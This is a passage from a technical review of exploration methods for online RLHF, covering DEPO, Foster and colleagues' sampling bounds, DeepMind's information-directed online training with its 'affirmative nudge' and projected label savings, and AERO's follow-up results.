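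Both exploratory methods also produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues suspect that the exploration bonus is the cause, since lowering the log-probability of existing responses tends to favour longer ones. The bonus can therefore add to the bias towards length that reward models already have.

A separate test compared opponents using DPO with no bonus. After three rounds, the win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when the current policy wrote both responses and 89.4% when the reference policy wrote one of them. The average rewards printed for that round show the opposite order and contradict the paper's text, probably because two entries were swapped. If the win rates are right, they favour having the current policy write both responses, which Xie and colleagues warned against, at least when the policy is already finding good responses by itself. SE-POPO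 compromises by keeping its opponent fixed long enough for the proof to work and replacing it before it becomes too easy to beat.

### A bonus built from past comparisons

None of these methods records which kinds of response people have already compared. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that the methods' bonuses are often averages over responses the current policy would write, which can't be estimated reliably from the limited data on past comparisons. A few labels that are wrong by chance may make some kind of response look poor. The policy then stops producing such responses, and the mistake can last for many rounds.

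The DEPO method restores an explicit uncertainty estimate to the bonus. It represents each response by the average of a frozen language model's last-layer outputs, compressed by a fixed random projection. For a pair of responses, the uncertainty b is the confidence width that other researchers use for reward models, computed from these representations and multiplied by a scale γ. b is large when the responses differ in ways that past comparisons rarely covered. DEPO adds b to the predicted reward gap before computing the probability that the policy's response beats the opponent's. This rewards the policy for writing responses that differ from the opponent's in unfamiliar ways. As in SE-POPO, the opponent is an earlier policy that is replaced at intervals.

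The version for actual training differs from this in an important way. To avoid generating new responses, the program evaluates the bonus only on past pairs, using

σ(β log(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) + b)

where y′ is the opponent's response. For a past pair, b doesn't depend on the policy, so it can only change how strongly training pushes. That push is proportional to the slope of the logistic function. When the policy gives y′ its reference probability, the slope is 0.25 without any uncertainty and 0.10 with b = 2, so uncertainty weakens the push. When the policy has made y′ much less likely and the first term is −2, the same b raises the slope from 0.10 to 0.25. The practical bonus therefore acts mainly as protection for uncertain responses that the policy has started to abandon. This addresses the original complaint, but it does little to send the policy anywhere new. It also raises the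 probability of the opponent's responses, whereas SE-POPO's shortcut lowers it.

In theory, the scale γ should include a factor that grows exponentially with the possible size of the reward gap, the same dependence that SE-POPO removed from its bound. In practice, the program sets γ so that the median past pair always has about the same b. This keeps training stable, but a typical bonus no longer shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so b measures how unfamiliar a pair is relative to others, not how much remains to be learned.

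Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently outperformed strong baselines across benchmarks. They also prove a regret bound that adapts to how well the sampled pairs cover the representation space. The bound applies to the theoretical bonus, so only the benchmark results support the practical version.

### What the starting model has to contain

All of these guarantees count comparisons. They say little about the computation needed to find the responses worth comparing, which Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study separately. In their framework, a learner can reach the language model only by sampling from it. They count the rewards that the learner asks for and the samples that it draws. The policies have the form

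π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β)

where φ is a fixed list of d features and training adjusts only the weights θ, much as if a developer trained a network's last layer and froze the rest.

Coverage here means the largest value of π★(y | x)/π₀(y | x), which is roughly the number of reference samples needed to find a response the best policy would produce. It differs from coverability, which uses the most favourable distribution instead of the reference policy. XPO needs about d²/ε² labels for these policies, however poor the coverage.

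However, Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on computation. If there are N possible responses, a learner must either request at least N/8 rewards or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)) and the coverage, where d is the number of features. With β = 0.01 and a million features, both exponentials are about 5 × 10²¹, so coverage normally sets the limit.

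The proof uses a problem in which the learner must find one excellent response among many ordinary ones. The learner can either search for weights θ under which the policy would produce that response, where the number of directions to try grows exponentially with d, or sample from the starting model until the response appears. In the example with A and B, XPO found B immediately because one of its two candidate policies already produced it, but with a realistic set of policies, finding the right candidate is the step that takes the most computation.

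Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that achieves good efficiency in both labels and samples when coverage is good:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the starting model. Ask for rewards only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs haven't covered, judged by the same kind of confidence width as in DEPO.
2. Fit a reward to the answers. Whenever the difference between two responses is still too uncertain, treat their rewards as equal.
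3. Draw responses from the starting model and accept or reject them at random, so that the accepted ones follow the best policy for this adjusted reward. Ask about an accepted response and an ordinary one, refit the reward and repeat.

The algorithm requests labels for only a limited number of the pairs it draws in step 1, however many it draws, so extra computation reduces the risk of missing an unfamiliar difference without using more labels. Step 2 can be cautious where XPO would be optimistic, because the algorithm has already requested labels for the unfamiliar differences it found. The total number of samples grows in proportion to the coverage and the square of the number of labels. Running the finished policy also takes a lot of computation, since it draws a number of samples roughly proportional to the coverage for each response.

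Another of their theorems bears directly on XPO. It shows that a method can't be efficient in both labels and computation if it explores using only policies of the form above and returns one of them at the end. This holds even if the method's running time is allowed to grow polynomially with the coverage. SpannerSampling avoids this limit because accepting and rejecting samples produces a distribution that no single θ describes. Changing the training loss therefore can't achieve everything that XPO's guarantee seemed to offer, because someone still has to minimise that loss.

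How much this matters depends on the task. Foster and colleagues cite studies of repeated sampling in which existing models had good coverage of tasks that people care about. If a model writes a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, a developer can feasibly find it by sampling, and careful exploration then reduces the number of labels needed. If the model would write a correct proof only once in 10²⁰ attempts, finding it this way is impractical, even though a person could check the proof in an afternoon.

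Exploring a response token by token could relax the limit. If the best policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the reference policy does, it makes the whole response about a million times as likely. Foster and colleagues prove that this kind of exploration can replace the whole-response ratio with a token-level measure of coverage. Their result requires the best policy to have the same simple form at every token, a stronger condition than the one for whole responses.

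## Online training with uncertainty-guided questions

XPO and similar methods change the policy's loss to push the policy towards unfamiliar responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead use an ensemble to choose which responses to compare, as their group did in its 2024 experiment with Thompson sampling. This time they also train the policy after every batch of comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 simulated labels, their policy matched one trained offline on 200,000. They project that a million labels would match a billion, but that projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the data.

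### Four methods on the same prompts

The policy starts as a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that has had supervised training but no RLHF. The prompts come from an internal collection covering writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics, science and other topics. The team used 200,000 of them for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulates the rater, sampling preference labels from a Bradley-Terry model as in the 2024 experiment. The win rate compares the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on the evaluation prompts. Both models always choose the most likely next token.

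The team compared four methods:

- **Offline RLHF:** the starting model writes every response that the rater compares. The program fits a reward model to all the labels and then trains the policy against it.
- **Periodic RLHF:** after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, the program retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points, using all the labels so far. The newest policy writes the next responses.
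- **Online RLHF:** the program updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels, continuing from their current weights. The rater compares two responses picked at random from 16.
- **Information-directed exploration:** this is online RLHF, except that an ensemble picks the two responses.

The last two methods generate the same number of responses for each label, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of how much choosing better questions helps. The information-directed version's reward model has a more complex output head, but the team found that this kind of head did not help the other methods.

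They also tried updating the policy from labels without a reward model, as DPO does. The best version they found performed better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF.

### One round of training

The ensemble has 100 members that share one large network, and each member has its own small trained network and fixed prior network. A round of information-directed exploration goes as follows:

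1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing each token from the five most likely.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt, every ensemble member predicts the probability that the rater prefers the first. The program picks the pair for which these predictions vary most.
3. The simulated rater labels the 64 chosen pairs.
4. The program updates the shared network and the reward model's main output head on the new labels. It then updates the ensemble members, holding the shared network fixed.
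5. The program updates the policy on the labelled pairs, and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. It then does a second update on 64 new prompts, using pairs picked by their scores and no new labels.

The ensemble affects only the choice of questions. The policy learns from the main head's score, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

The online method generates about 32 responses for each label, 16 for the labelled prompt and 16 for a new one, which comes to about 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. Offline RLHF generates two responses for each of its 200,000 labels and roughly 400,000 more while training the policy, for a total of about 800,000. The online method therefore uses fewer labels without generating more text, although it also has to train and run the ensemble.

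### A policy update with a moving anchor

For a pair of responses y and y′, the online methods change the policy's weights in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) × ∇ log π(y | x) − β × sum over the tokens t in y of π̄(t) × ∇ log(π̄(t) / π(t))

where

- p is the reward model's probability that y beats y′,
- ε is the affirmative nudge, a small positive constant,
- ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely,
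- π̄ is the anchor, a running average of recent policies,
- π(t) and π̄(t) are the probabilities of token t given the prompt and the text before it,
- β sets the strength of the pull towards the anchor.

Without ε, the first part is REINFORCE with p − ½ as the reward. A reward gap of 2 gives a signal of 0.38 and a gap of 10 gives just under 0.5, so a greatly inflated score can't produce a much larger signal than a good one. The program uses every pair in both orders, so signals of equal size raise the probability of the likely winner and lower that of the likely loser.

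Standard RLHF penalises distance from a fixed reference policy. Here, the anchor moves after each batch:

new anchor weights = η × old anchor weights + (1 − η) × new policy weights

where η is between 0 and 1. If η were 0.99, for example, the anchor would mostly reflect the last hundred or so batches. Because the anchor follows the policy, it limits how fast the policy can move but not how far it can eventually go. The exact solution for a fixed reference policy therefore no longer describes where training ends.

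In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised badly. Online RLHF always continues from the current policy, which makes fresh labels more important. Its reward model gets new labels after every small change in the policy, so the policy has less time to exploit an error in the reward model.

The anchor term resembles forward KL, but the printed formula includes only the tokens that the policy sampled, whereas the full divergence includes the whole vocabulary at each position. Suppose the policy and the anchor both give one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. The full divergence correctly leaves the policy unchanged, but the printed formula, averaged over samples, makes the more likely token even more likely. The formula may be shorthand for the full sum, but anyone reimplementing the method would have to choose which version to use.

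### The affirmative nudge

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then "tank", meaning their performance collapses. A developer can return to a policy saved before the collapse, or delay the collapse by lowering the learning rate. In the team's tests, adding ε to every signal prevented the collapse without slowing learning, and gave better results than either of these remedies.

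Suppose the reward model gives y a 70% chance of beating y′, and ε is 0.05. The signals for y and y′ change from +0.20 and −0.20 to +0.25 and −0.15. If the two responses are equally good, both signals change from 0 to +0.05. The program now lowers the probability of a response only if its chance of winning is below 45%.

The paper doesn't explain why this works, but research on a closely related device suggests an answer. Adding a constant to every signal is the same as lowering the baseline in REINFORCE. Let μ be the distribution that the training responses come from. The average effect of the nudge is then

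ε × average over μ of ∇ log π(y | x) = −ε × ∇ KL(μ ‖ π)

This follows because KL(μ ‖ π) is the average of log μ − log π over μ, and only the second term depends on the policy. The nudge therefore pulls the policy towards μ. If μ is the current policy, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, and the nudge has no effect on average.

In DeepMind's training, μ differs from the policy in at least two ways. Each token in a response comes from the five most likely at that step, and the program selects pairs by score or uncertainty. The nudge could therefore be keeping the policy close to text that it has recently written and the reward model has recently scored. Without the nudge, lowering the probability of responses that lose a comparison moves probability to other text, some of which may be nonsense. The paper does not test this conjecture.

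Analyses of off-policy training, where the responses come from a policy other than the one being trained, support this reading. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline in the AsymRE method amounts to ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy's responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that this imitation discourages the policy from choosing responses that its reward model overrates, which would also reduce over-optimisation.

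*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that guaranteeing stable training with a shifted baseline risks some performance, because the shift must generally be large enough to remove every negative signal. In DeepMind's formula, that would require ε = ½. A small ε doesn't guarantee stability, so the evidence for it is that it worked in these runs.

The nudge could also reduce variety, since it makes the sampled tokens more likely and the others less likely. The team's win rates wouldn't reflect a loss of variety because they use only the single most likely answer to each prompt.

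### A tenfold saving in labels

Periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration did best. Its measured win rate with 20,000 labels was higher than offline RLHF's with 200,000, so it needed less than a tenth as many labels to match offline RLHF.

The saving comes from both online training and better questions. Offline RLHF labels only the starting model's responses, and online RLHF removes this handicap even without the ensemble. The paper doesn't report how many labels the ensemble saves by itself. The 2024 experiment found a tenfold saving from the choice of questions alone, but it used a frozen policy and different models, so the two results can't be combined.

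The offline method differs from the online ones in other ways too. It trains the policy on two random responses to each prompt, whereas the online methods also use the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16, and it has no affirmative nudge. It does have an advantage in how its final policy is chosen. The program saves the policy every 160 updates and keeps the version with the best win rate on the tuning prompts, using simulator feedback that doesn't count towards the 200,000 labels. The team says it developed all four methods by trial and error, adjusting the design and settings of each.

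In one printed example, the policies must work out how far a man walked at 10 km/h, given that he would have gone 20 km further in the same time at 14 km/h. The offline policy sets up the right equations but makes an algebra mistake and concludes that none of the options is correct. The information-directed policy finds the extra speed of 4 km/h, divides to get 5 hours and correctly answers 50 km. The team chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often such improvements occur.

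### From twenty thousand labels to a million

For the projection, the team fitted a curve of this form to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. At n = a the win rate is 50%, so the policy matches the starting model. The exponent b determines how fast the shortfall from 100% shrinks. If b is 0.1, ten times as many labels reduce the shortfall by about a fifth.

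Write n₁, a₁ and b₁ for information-directed exploration and n₂, a₂ and b₂ for offline RLHF. The two methods have equal win rates when (n₁/a₁)^b₁ = (n₂/a₂)^b₂. Taking logarithms gives

log n₂ = (b₁/b₂) × log n₁ + a constant

The projection therefore depends heavily on the ratio of the two exponents. The measured result pairs 20,000 labels with 200,000, and the projection pairs 1 million with 1 billion. Between these two points, the online labels increase 50-fold and the offline labels 5,000-fold, which implies a ratio of log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.18. Keeping the first point fixed, other ratios would give:

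| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels needed to match 1 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 2 | 500 million | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 billion | 2,400 |

An error of 10% in the ratio changes the gain by a factor of about 2.3. Such an error could easily arise, because the curve grows slowly and a small difference in win rate therefore corresponds to a large difference in labels. If the offline exponent were 0.1 and the win rate 70%, raising the win rate by one point would take 40% more labels. The evaluation uses 1,000 prompts, so sampling error alone could be around one point. Asghari and colleagues state no margin of error for the projected gain.

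The curve's form is also doubtful at large n, because it approaches a win rate of 100%. On some prompts, the starting model already gives the best possible answer, so even a perfect policy can only tie. If a tenth of prompts were like this, the win rate could not exceed 95%. Such a ceiling could raise or lower the projected gain. No number of offline labels would match the online method if offline RLHF levelled off below it, but offline RLHF might gradually catch up if the online method levelled off first.

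The offline projection is for 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used in the experiment, and nobody is likely to check it. The online projection would be much easier to test, since a million simulated labels would need only five times as many prompts as the experiment. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also describes the measured saving as solid within the simulator and urges caution about the thousandfold figure.

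### Why picking the most uncertain pair may work here

The rule for choosing pairs is essentially infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues. The new paper shows that infomax can do well in this setting, and there are several possible reasons. It doesn't include Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show that the ranking has reversed.

One difference is that the policy now improves along with the reward model. In 2024, the responses came from a frozen model that kept producing poor ones, and infomax repeatedly selected pairs of these for comparison. A policy in training gradually stops producing them. If two kinds of poor response each make up a quarter of the policy's output, a set of 16 samples contains both kinds 98% of the time. Once each kind falls to 1% of the output, only 2% of sets contain both, so infomax can rarely select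 a pair that compares them.

A second possible reason is that the labelled pairs no longer have to be good training examples for the policy. In the tests by Melikidze and colleagues, infomax pairs were worse than random ones for DPO but about as good for training a reward model. In DeepMind's method, the labels train the reward model, and the policy also learns from separate pairs with a large gap in score.

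The ensemble is also ten times as large as in 2024. It uses random networks to keep its members' predictions different, and training now adjusts the network on which the members are built. Better uncertainty estimates might have helped infomax more than they helped Thompson sampling, but no experiment has separated the effects of these changes.

Part of the benefit may come from avoiding pairs of near-identical responses. In the team's example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative, the rule ranks "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. For a question about why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933, the responses in the least informative pair say the same thing in almost the same words, while those in the most informative pair support the answer with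 different arguments.

The team produced these examples with the ensemble's initial weights, before training on any labels. Its members were still random networks applied to the language model's features, so their disagreement mostly reflects how differently the model represents the two responses. Early in training, picking the two most dissimilar responses might work nearly as well as using an ensemble, but the paper doesn't test this.

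The name "information-directed" can also be misleading. Information-directed sampling, an established bandit method, picks the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained, so it avoids informative questions when their expected regret is too high. DeepMind's rule does not account for regret. In the earlier example with four candidates, using variance as a rough measure of information, the ratio is about 2 for the two good responses and 55 for the two poor ones. Information-directed sampling would therefore choose the good pair, while DeepMind's rule would choose the poor pair.

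### Beyond one simulated rater

As in 2024, the simulated rater both supplies the labels and evaluates the results. If it rewards long answers or confident mistakes, the most efficient learner will learn to produce them soonest and get the highest win rate. The experiment measures how quickly a policy learns one reward model's preferences, without separately checking whether the answers are better.

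A policy can score well with the model that labeled its training data and still do worse on a separate test. Oh and colleagues trained policies with labels from a weak reward model and often saw win rates above 90% when the same model judged them, while accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a far stronger judge, so this problem is probably smaller, but win rates from a single simulator can't rule it out.

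Human raters would also slow the process down. The method updates both models after every 64 labels, so a million labels would require 15,625 consecutive batches. At ten minutes per batch, labelling would take about 108 days of round-the-clock work. Offline labelling has no such limit, because any number of people can work at once. Larger batches would shorten the process, but the program would then choose more of its questions with an outdated ensemble.

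No independent replication appears to have been published. An exact one would be difficult because the prompts and the simulated rater are internal to Google, and the paper doesn't give the values of ε, β or η. The team says it did not intend to provide enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

The closest later experiment, in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), supports the general approach but showed smaller savings. The program also decides which prompts to send for labelling, which the DeepMind team had listed as future work. Each member of an ensemble votes for the best of 20 responses to a prompt. If the votes are widely spread compared with those for other prompts in the batch, the program requests an outside label. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair itself, and that label is used to train only the policy. The program picks the pairs for outside labels much as SEA,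 Liu and colleagues' method, picks pairs for paid raters.

They compared AERO with passive online DPO and with SEA. The table shows final win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, with the number of outside labels in brackets:

| Policy | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
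| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30 to 40% fewer labels than SEA and about half as many as online DPO, with win rates at least as high. Choosing the same share of prompts at random produced a worse policy at every label budget, averaged over three runs. This is evidence that ensemble disagreement helped select which prompts to label. But the comparison is with other online methods, so it doesn't test whether there is a tenfold saving over offline training. The 8-billion-parameter results come from a single run, and a reward model again supplied the labels, this time without random variation.

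Tests with human labels are rare. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes one on simulated control tasks, with preferences from crowd workers. Choosing questions by disagreement did not improve any method over choosing them at random, although active selection had helped on some tasks with simulated labels. The result is hard to interpret because no method predicted the workers' choices well, and the tasks did not involve language. People may also disagree with each other in ways that a model of a single rater can't represent, and DeepMind's simulator and reward model both assume that one reward function underlies every choice.
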